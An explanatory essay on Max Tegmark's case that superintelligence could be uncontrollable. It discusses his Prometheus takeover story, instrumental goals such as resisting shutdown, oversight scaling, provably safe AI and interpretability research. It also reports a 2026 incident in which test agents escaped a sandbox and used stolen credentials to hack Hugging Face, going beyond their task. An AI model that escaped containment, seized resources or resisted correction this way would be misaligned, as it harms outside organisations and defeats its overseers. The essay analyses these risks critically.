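# Max Tegmark on Uncontrollable AI and the Race to Build It

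## Tegmark's path to AI and the ideas of Life 3.0

Max Tegmark, born in Stockholm in 1967, is a Swedish-American physicist and machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and one of the best-known campaigners against building AI that people cannot control. He spent about twenty-five years on cosmology and quantum information. Much of that work involved extracting precise facts about the universe from maps of galaxies and of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In the 2010s he turned to AI. According to the biography on the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page, his current safety research is on "guaranteed safe AI" and mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithm a trained neural network carries out.

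The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Tegmark founded it in March 2014 with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025) still listed him as its president in April 2025, but FLI's *Our people* page now lists him as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

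Tegmark's arguments rely on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match human ones. An intelligence explosion might lead from AGI to superintelligence. In this runaway process, a machine good enough at designing AI improves itself, and each improved version is better at making the next. The British mathematician Irving Good described the idea in 1965.

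### Asking for research, 2014 to 2017

Tegmark entered the public debate on AI by asking for more safety research. In May 2014 he published an op-ed in The Independent with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They took the idea seriously because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. In the short term, AI's effects would depend on who controlled it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". (Tegmark later called the chance of failing to control AI the Compton constant.) They were alarmed by how few people were working on the problem and could name only four institutes that were, all nonprofits, including FLI.

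FLI set about changing that at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, over the first weekend of January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and barred participants from repeating others' remarks without permission, so that people building AI could talk candidly. The organising committee included Tegmark and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were among the speakers at a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

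At the meeting, FLI circulated an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", was mild. DeepMind's founders signed, as did leading AI researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Signing was easy because it committed no one to building AI more slowly. Within weeks, Galef (2015) announced a gift on FLI's behalf in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. By July, 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million in grants (Fortune, 2015).

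A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Two of them bear directly on Tegmark's later campaigns. Under "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under "Common Good", developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity. The signatories therefore accepted that somebody might build superintelligence and set terms for doing so, but they included no means of enforcing those terms.

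### What Life 3.0 argues

The book that made Tegmark's views widely known, *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in August of the same year. Its title comes from a classification that Tegmark explains in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt in Scientific American. He defines life very broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. He calls an organism's body its "hardware" and the knowledge and algorithms it uses to decide what to do its "software".

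Tegmark classes bacteria as Life 1.0. Some can swim towards sugar by reversing their flagella when the concentration drops. This rule evolved and is encoded in their DNA, along with the design of the flagella; no individual bacterium learned it. Humans are Life 2.0 because their bodies are a product of evolution but they acquire most of their software after birth, by learning. Tegmark puts the storage capacity of human DNA at about a gigabyte and that of the brain's synapses at roughly 100 terabytes, so a baby could not be born speaking perfect English. Learning also makes adaptation faster. Bacteria may take many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, whereas a girl who finds out that she has a peanut allergy can stop eating peanuts at once. Life 3.0 would redesign its hardware as well as its software. The boundaries are fuzzy, and Tegmark suggests 1.1 for mice and 2.1 for present-day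 people, who can have pacemakers and artificial knees.

Physics Today's reviewer complained that under this definition a bacterium might not count as life while an electronic thermostat would. The complaint seems wrong on both counts, since bacteria copy themselves and thermostats don't. The later argument depends little on the word "life" and far more on the definition of intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", which doesn't require neurons or feelings. That definition appears in the glossary copied out in sive.rs' *Life 3.0* notes.

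In *Substrate-Independence*, Tegmark (2017) argues that a machine could match or exceed human intelligence because memory, computation and learning don't depend on a particular material such as carbon. He compares them to waves. A physicist can work out how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway without knowing what air is made of, because the wave equation uses only one property of the air, the speed of the wave. Memory needs something with many stable states, which can be ink marks or electric charges. Computation needs matter that can be arranged into simple building blocks. One such block is the NAND gate, which takes two bits and outputs 0 only when both are 1; with enough of them, one can build any computation. An artificial neural network learns by changing numbers. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of each connection, and applies a fixed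 function to the result, and training adjusts the strengths. Tegmark adds that the laws of physics permit about 33 orders of magnitude more computing than the machines of 2017 could do, a limit that would take over two centuries to reach even if computing power doubled every couple of years.

This is a good argument that superhuman machines are possible, but it doesn't show when they could be built or how hard that would be. Leonardo Impett raised the second point in New Left Review, writing that Tegmark had no time for the engineer's practical difficulties.

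### The Omega Team

Tegmark (2017) opens the book with a short story about what might happen if the difficulties were overcome all at once. A secret group inside a technology company, the Omegas, has built an AI called Prometheus that is mediocre at most things but strong at programming AI systems. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once, by 2 p.m. its fifth version is astonishing them, and by nightfall its tenth is earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The Omegas earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on renting computers.

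The Omegas are frightened of Prometheus and take precautions. It has no internet connection, and programs it writes for outside use run inside a stripped-down simulated computer. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out, and then the Omegas wipe the memory. They give up the video-game market because a game needs full access to the player's machine and could not run under these restrictions. Films are safer, and within three months of its launch, a media company selling Prometheus's animated series takes in over $100 million a day. Shell companies then release Prometheus's inventions, trusted news channels shift public opinion, and parties that the Omegas secretly favour win elections in country after country, until an alliance of companies under the Omegas' control is in effect a world government.

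Prometheus never escapes in this story. A few people whom nobody chose take control of the planet through money, technology and persuasion, with only the occasional coup. The Omegas act because they are convinced that if they hold back, someone less idealistic will get there first. Tegmark leaves their final plan unstated and asks readers whether anything like this could happen, and whether they would want it to. In the fourth chapter he considers two darker continuations, under the headings "Totalitarianism" and "Prometheus Takes Over the World".

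### Whose goals win

The second of those continuations depends on what Prometheus is trying to do. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, argues that as long as machines are fairly dumb, human goals will prevail in the end, however much trouble the machines cause in the meantime. But if intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals, a superintelligence is by definition better than people at accomplishing its goals, so its goals would prevail instead. It could harm people without hating them. Tegmark compares it to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods a valley with an anthill in it. It doesn't need conscious wishes either, because Tegmark counts anything as having a goal if its behaviour is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause.

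He divides the alignment problem into making AI learn our goals, adopt them, and keep them. Learning them is hard because what people ask for leaves out most of what they want. Even a system that models human wishes perfectly well might pursue something else. Tegmark also does not assume that a self-improving machine that starts out friendly will stay friendly. Others commonly argue that it will protect its friendliness, for the same reason that hardly anyone would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ and made them want to kill their family. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Tegmark answers that children become far more intelligent as they grow up and do not always keep their childhood goals. A machine that comes to understand the world better might likewise drop its original aims. He says that nobody yet knows how to build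 an AI guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it can be done. Another unsolved problem is whose goals to give it. He wanted both problems solved before anyone develops a superintelligence.

### Twelve futures, and the price of refusing them

In the fifth chapter, Tegmark sets out twelve outcomes, from a "libertarian utopia" to self-destruction. In "enslaved god", people keep a superintelligence confined and use it to produce technology and wealth, much as the Omegas do. He doubts this would be stable if rival groups each had one, because a group that believed its own was stronger would be tempted to strike first. In "zookeeper", the AI is in charge and keeps some humans around, the way people keep zoo animals.

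Two other outcomes avoid that contest. A "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that prevents anyone from building another but otherwise leaves people alone. In the "1984" outcome, a human-run surveillance state bans research into superintelligence.

The last of these is close to what Tegmark then thought giving up technology would require. According to the sive.rs notes, he argued that giving up technology broadly is workable only if "a global totalitarian state" enforces it. If some countries or groups gave up a transformative technology and others did not, the defectors would gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. FLI now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is much narrower than giving up technology in general, but the point about defectors applies to narrow bans too.

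In 2017 Tegmark advised deciding what future we want with AI before worrying about how to get there. He told Science Friday that he asks students who come to him for career advice where they want to be in ten years, and he thought society should ask itself the same question about AI.

### Two readings of the book

The computer scientist Haym Hirsh, reviewing *Life 3.0* in *Science*, called it "highly readable", but pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a more detailed analysis of how AI might get from its present state to AGI and beyond. Hanson, who had been a panellist in Puerto Rico, thought the lack of detail was the book's main problem. He argues on Overcoming Bias that the book is mainly about a sudden explosion in software, and hardly about redesigning hardware. Such an explosion would require a simple, general method, still undiscovered, by which a computer gets better at intelligence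 in the abstract and only afterwards applies it to particular tasks. Hanson objects that people mostly learn specific skills and are notoriously bad at transferring them. Technology has also mostly advanced gradually, with leading teams only modestly ahead, and Tegmark himself reports having seen "fairly steady progress" in AI. Hanson finds little support for the claim that many AIs would tend to become one, besides intuition and a long historical trend towards larger-scale coordination.

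This is a persuasive criticism of the Omega story. Tegmark concedes part of it, since he calls the speed of takeoff a major controversy and spends much of the same chapter on slower scenarios with several competing powers. How much the criticism weakens the rest of the book depends on whether trial and error still works. Hanson thinks it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems and then fix them, and a gradual takeoff would leave time for that. Tegmark replies that a single accident with a sufficiently powerful technology can do more harm than all its benefits are worth, so the first mistake may leave nobody able to learn from it. Slower progress would help, but researchers would still have to work out how to make a machine keep its goals.

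### FLI's money and a withdrawn grant

FLI had become rich by the time Tegmark's campaigns shifted from supporting research to urging restraint. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's 2015 gift. That July FLI announced a new $25 million grant programme funded by Buterin.

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper, and that Tegmark had signed the letter of intent. Tegmark's brother had written for the newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had rejected the grant long before any journalist asked about it, because of what its background checks uncovered. FLI said that it finds antisemitic, white-supremacist and racist ideologies despicable and would never knowingly support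 a group that held them.

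## Why Tegmark thinks superintelligence could not be controlled

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark treated control of a superintelligence as an unsolved problem. He now thinks that anyone who built one soon would probably lose control of it. He made most of the case in late 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript. The argument has three premises:

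1. Superintelligence is possible and may come soon.
2. Machines that outperform people at everything and pursue goals need not stay under human control.
3. Nobody knows a method that would keep them there.

If all this is right, building superintelligence now would probably lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that shape events. The claim that machines need not obey is modest, and for much of the debate Tegmark claimed only that nobody could guarantee a good outcome. To show that loss of control is highly likely, he needs a reason to expect things to go wrong by default, and his critics mostly dispute that step.

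### The Munk Debate

Tegmark defended an earlier version of the case at a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it alongside him. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists their opponents as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

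Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36, so LeCun and Mitchell won by gaining three points. A reader posted those final figures under von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), which had first reported 61 to 39. The vote is poor evidence because the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email. The larger side also had more people to lose. When von Wendt's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader pointed out that if a tenth of each side changes its mind, a two-thirds majority drops to about 63%, whatever the quality of the arguments.

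LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible and expected engineers to make it docile, while Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time.

### How soon it might come

Few of Tegmark's critics deny that superintelligence is physically possible, but they disagree with him about when it might be built. Tegmark argues that it is possible because intelligence doesn't depend on the material it is made of. Ball agreed that the laws of physics don't rule out dangerous AI.

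Tegmark rarely commits to a date, but the dates he takes seriously have moved closer. He told Ball that around 2019 most professors he knew thought machines were decades away from mastering language and basic knowledge at a human level. At the Munk Debate he said superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future. By late 2025 he saw "some reasonable chance" that AGI, and maybe superintelligence, would exist within three to five years. On 30 July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said AGI had not arrived, but most company leaders expected it that year or within the next two years.

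Tegmark also cites a paper he wrote with Bengio and others, in which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on a scale where 100% is AGI. OpenAI released those models in March 2023 and August 2025, so a straight line through the two scores would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the missing abilities may be harder or easier to gain than the earlier ones. Tegmark names long-term memory as one of the worst gaps.

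After AGI he expects things to speed up, through the intelligence explosion that Hanson doubted.

Objections about timing have a long history. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2014 that current programs could not pass fourth-grade science tests, as quoted in University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He later surveyed experts and treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that a catastrophe can't be ignored just because most experts expect it to be more than 25 years away. That seems right, and Etzioni's examples of what software couldn't do are now out of date.

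LeCun gave a more technical version in Toronto, arguing that current methods still lacked important elements. He also predicted, as one of von Wendt's readers recalled, that large language models would soon be obsolete. Three years later companies are still building on them, and Tegmark can point to systems that prove new mathematical theorems. LeCun may yet be right that something is missing. Mitchell argued from history that researchers in the 1960s had also thought they were close. That is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it is weak evidence about systems that people can now test directly.

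The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them are separate processes that each take time. Their argument is persuasive about hospitals and law firms. It has less force against Tegmark, because a laboratory could lose control of a system it had never sold. They would answer that they also reject fast takeoff, and on that point they and Tegmark disagree about how quickly AI can improve AI.

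### Why smarter machines might not obey

As with the flooded anthill, Tegmark's case doesn't require malice or a wish for power for its own sake. A system told to prove a theorem can't do so after being switched off, so a plan that includes staying on is more likely to succeed. A plan that also includes getting more computers or stopping anybody from changing the task may be better still. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Very different final goals lead to much the same instrumental goals, so people might expect a machine to resist interference even if they know nothing about its purpose.

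Von Wendt, who supports Tegmark's side, compares this to evolution, in which selection for reproduction alone has given animals ways of finding food, fighting and defending themselves. He adds that a machine could behave like this without consciousness or emotions, but it would need what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls "strategic awareness", a model of the world in which the machine itself is part of its plans.

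In 2026 Tegmark often made the point by comparing superintelligence to a new species. He told the physicist Brian Keating in an interview that AI fits the description because it can copy itself, which echoes his 2017 definition of life. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reports his comparison with how people treat animals. They keep horses because they find them useful or like them, and they destroy ants that get in the way. In his example, if superintelligent robots decided to cover California with data centres and people tried to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots might treat the people as an obstacle and justify their response as self-defence. He made the same point on Democracy Now! by saying that humans are not the ones in the cages at a zoo.

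The comparison relies on assumptions that Tegmark's argument has yet to establish. Species compete because natural selection favours those that do, whereas companies choose the purposes they train AI systems for. The copying in Tegmark's story also requires robots that can clear land, build factories and make more robots. Software agents can copy files, but they can't yet run an economy without people.

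LeCun's main reply was that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. Among humans he has a point, since the cleverest people are seldom in charge. Von Wendt answered that the cleverest *species* is in charge. The robots in Tegmark's California story wanted data centres and had no wish to dominate anyone, so LeCun's objection misses the instrumental version of the argument. LeCun also argued that engineers will build docile systems because nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous one. This is a prediction about companies under competitive pressure, and it is much easier to doubt.

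Mitchell objected that talk of existential risk was "ungrounded speculation" and that a computer has no will of its own. She also argued that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really want. It probably would be, but it could understand what people want without acting on it. People understand fairly well what chickens and pigs want and farm them anyway. Her complaint about evidence was stronger, because in 2023 Tegmark's side relied mostly on reasoning about machines that did not exist. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Tegmark relied too heavily on speculation and on the authority of worried experts.

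A reader of von Wendt's post raised a more careful objection. The reader accepted that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but argued that this shows only that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely, because developers might find it fairly easy to give machines good goals. If they do, LeCun is right in practice even though the theory allows for disaster.

Etzioni argued in 2014 that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared saying that AI would start acting for its own purposes to saying that a calculator would start making its own calculations. The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is a good one, and Tegmark uses it himself. He is enthusiastic about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, which far exceeds human ability at one task and has no goals of its own. But companies now sell agents, systems that carry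 out long tasks with little supervision, so engineers are deliberately adding the autonomy that Etzioni said would not come with intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the picture of AI as a species. They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without technical breakthroughs or drastic policy, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In the future they describe, much of people's work consists of controlling AI. Tegmark complained to Keating that people who expect humans always to stay in charge don't explain how they would control billions of machines that think faster and share what they learn almost instantly. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that humans will always stay in charge. They describe what they consider the median outcome, assign no probabilities to it, and say they don't know what comes afterwards, which is the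 period Tegmark worries about.

Ball questioned the link between ability and danger. He guessed that by about 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics, written better code than anyone and sped up AI research, but he did not expect it to threaten human control. He wanted someone to show him each step that would lead to extinction, as he could for a pandemic, from a model that reasons about biology to a virus in a laboratory. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide couldn't have predicted how a nausea drug would cause babies to be born without arms or legs. This is a good argument for testing before release, but a weak one for thinking that loss of control is likely.

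### Whether anyone knows how to keep control

Tegmark told Ball that scientists broadly agreed the control problem was unsolved. He also said that people were closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than how to control it. James Mickens, a computer security researcher at Harvard, makes a more limited claim in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*. He says researchers have made some progress in understanding why models act as they do, but guaranteeing that a model will always act in line with human preferences is "still an open challenge".

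Hardly any of Tegmark's opponents claim to have such a guarantee. LeCun proposed to improve systems step by step until they were both superintelligent and benevolent. Ball argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and would have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. Tegmark replied, as he usually does to proposals for trial and error, that a single mistake may be too many. He would rather have proof of safety first. That may be hard to get without building something risky, since some of what researchers need to know may only show up in systems close to the dangerous kind. But Ball's plan depends on the constrained setting actually containing the system.

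### The Compton constant

Tegmark uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that building superintelligence leads to loss of control. The term refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction and ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. In Engels, Baek and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three of his students recommend calculating the constant and begin by estimating how often weaker AI systems would fail to oversee stronger ones.

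The Guardian reported in May 2025 that Tegmark had made a similar calculation and arrived at 90%. He wanted AI companies to work out their own figures, because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

Tegmark's estimate has a different basis from Compton's. Physicists in 1945 could use the measured behaviour of atomic nuclei to assess whether a reaction in air would sustain itself. Nobody has an equivalent theory of superintelligence, and nobody has built one, so there is no data on how often such systems escape. The 90% figure applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. It also assumes that the builders' methods of control are not much better than today's, and that what people have learned from current models applies to far more capable ones.

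Other people's estimates differ widely, and they don't all refer to the same event, since people could lose control of AI and survive. In Toronto, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Ball said 0.01%, and later explained that he made it up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Tegmark's 90% is best read as expressing how little he trusts current methods.

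### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them to find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents used stolen credentials and apparently chose Hugging Face because it had information that would help with the task, according to the Associated Press account in Inquirer, *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later counted more than 1,200 agents involved and 700 taking a direct part, according to *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026). The agents exchanged over 70,000 files and messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

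Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". He said on Democracy Now! that an agent had tried for four and a half days to reach the open internet, succeeded, and then broken into four outside organisations. He acknowledged that the incident had not done enormous harm. He thought it showed that the most advanced AI had gone from being a chatbot that responds to questions to "an alien type of being" that could have its own goals.

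OpenAI gave the agents their goal, which was to do well on a test, so "goals of its own" overstates it. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Stealing somebody else's solution satisfied the benchmark, and the instructions didn't rule it out. Schneier's reading still helps Tegmark more than it hurts him, because the agents took up an aim that nobody had given them, getting into another company's servers, as a means to the aim they did have. This is the instrumental reasoning described earlier, observed in real systems, and it involved no wish to dominate. It also answers part of Mitchell's complaint that there was no evidence.

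Etzioni blamed the breakout on human error. Around the time of *Life 3.0*, he and Tegmark had given KUOW a joint interview in which both stressed AI's benefits. In October 2026 they debated the breakout in a New York Post video, and Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes how they disagreed over whether to blame rogue AI or people. Much of the evidence supports Etzioni. People at OpenAI asked for hacking, removed safeguards and built an enclosure that leaked. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI was wrong to assess the model's intent only once, at the start of the test, because a long task can create new risks as it goes on.

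But the two explanations are compatible. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, says an agent "goes rogue" when it takes action beyond the task someone asked it to perform. These agents did that, and human mistakes allowed them to. Attributing the problem to human error is also not very reassuring, since people will build and run whatever is supposed to contain a superintelligence. Etzioni says he and Tegmark did agree on the practical lessons: companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and nobody should give an AI system more access than its task requires.

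The incident is fairly damning on containment, because a leading company failed to hold agents that fall short of AGI while testing the skills that made escape likely. Several experts told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026), that the models appeared to have reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's own safety policy. Mickens was more guarded. He thought the breaches showed that even the leading laboratories can't guarantee alignment in all scenarios, and he noted that outsiders can't fully check the companies' accounts.

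OpenAI's statement, quoted by Common Dreams, says that Hugging Face had "detected and contained" the agent, so the incident was not a loss of control in Tegmark's sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the abilities that let models attack computer systems also let them help with defence. Tegmark is asking whether defenders would still notice in time if an AI outperformed them at everything, and that can't be determined from cases in which agents were caught.

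## Can AI be proved safe? Tegmark's proposal and his group's research

To solve the control problem, Tegmark proposes that before anyone runs a powerful AI system, a machine should check a mathematical proof that the system can't do specified kinds of harm. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro claim that only this approach guarantees control, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Omohundro, a computer scientist, was writing about the safety of autonomous technology by 2013.

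### From a trained network to checked code

Neural networks learn very well and are very hard to read. Machine-learned translators beat any translation program that people know how to write by hand, but nobody can read off what they have learned from the numbers inside them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a network's advantage lies in the learning. It can improve by small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible programs would take hopelessly long. Once the learning is over, they think, ordinary software could carry out the same algorithm just as efficiently. So they would keep the algorithm and discard the network:

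1. A network learns a task.
2. Another AI, with full access to the trained network, works out its algorithm and rewrites it as readable code.
3. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must and must not do, with AI helping them to avoid gaps.
4. AI writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A small trusted program checks the proof.
6. Special hardware runs only code whose proof has passed.

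Formal verification means using a computer to prove that a program meets a written specification. Engineers have long used it for chip designs and some critical software, but rarely for anything else, because it takes far more work than programming.

In step 4 the proof may come from an AI that nobody trusts, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who produced it or why. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one only means going through it line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that takes 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for people to inspect. If a hostile AI submitted a false proof, the checker would reject it. Their rule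 is therefore that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker".

This is the best idea in the proposal, because people would no longer need to know whether the AI that wrote the proof was aligned. Tegmark and Omohundro would even let people use an AI whose workings they can't understand, if it supplies a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

They would extend the checks to physical machines. AI chips would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers would make only sequences that come with a proof of safety. Tamper-proof chips would erase their cryptographic keys if somebody tried to open them. The checks would cover nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. The plan needs worldwide standards, and the two authors acknowledge that some of the components don't exist yet.

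Their argument that there is no other way relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. The argument works for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but people may still be unable to find the proof. A real machine may also fail in ways the description leaves out.

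### Bringing in the outside world

The following year Tegmark and Omohundro published a broader version of the proposal with Bengio, Russell and thirteen others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI that runs an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a dose changes blood sugar, the specification would set a minimum blood sugar level, and the verifier would prove that the doses never take blood sugar below that minimum.

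This version sets a lower standard for a guarantee, since a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm would be enough where outright proof is out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues are also more open about the difficulties, saying that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally.

Their case against relying on tests alone is strong. OpenAI and its outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers developed a deeper theory of why bridges stand up. AI has no such theory yet, and Tegmark's group at MIT devotes much of its research to starting one.

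### How a network adds days of the week

Step 2 depends on mechanistic interpretability, and a simple example shows what success would look like. Suppose a network has to calculate which day comes four days after Monday. It could place the seven days around a circle in steps of 2π/7, about 51 degrees, with Monday at angle 0. Adding four days means turning by 4 × 2π/7 = 8π/7, which lands on Friday. Starting from Saturday, at 10π/7, the same turn ends at 18π/7, which is one full turn plus 4π/7, or Wednesday. A researcher who found this algorithm could replace the network with one line of code whose properties are easy to prove: number the days from 0 to 6, add, and keep the remainder after dividing by 7.

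Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models do arrange the days of the week in a circle. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, with few active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. Many researchers had assumed that every feature was a single direction, varying only in strength, but a circle needs two dimensions. To test whether the models used the circle, the team moved the internal state from one day's position to another's and replaced the rest of the activity at that point with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in all of the layer's activity for the other day.

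Mistral 7B solved only 31 of the 49 weekday arithmetic problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 also represented the weekdays in a circle but solved only 8, an early hint that a model can have such a circle without using it to calculate.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later confirmed that hint for a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model stores months and weekdays in circles but doesn't add by rotating them. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

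That calculation also contains circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 7 or 12. This fits an earlier paper from Tegmark's group, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which proposed that models store a number as a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and add by combining helices.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, corrected a second detail, the claim that the circle represents time continuously. Engels and his co-authors had concluded this after seeing "very early on Monday" shift the model's state towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most about 6 degrees between days that lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the state along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted.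 The days of the week behave like seven separate states, which should make them easier to turn into code.

Even a network trained only to add may not use the obvious method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Some used the clock method, which adds angles as in the weekday example and requires the network to multiply. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which "pizza slice" the midpoint falls in.

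The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks made up for this by using several circles. One network was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three. Modest changes to a network's width or to its attention mechanism, which combines information from different inputs, could switch it from one method to the other.

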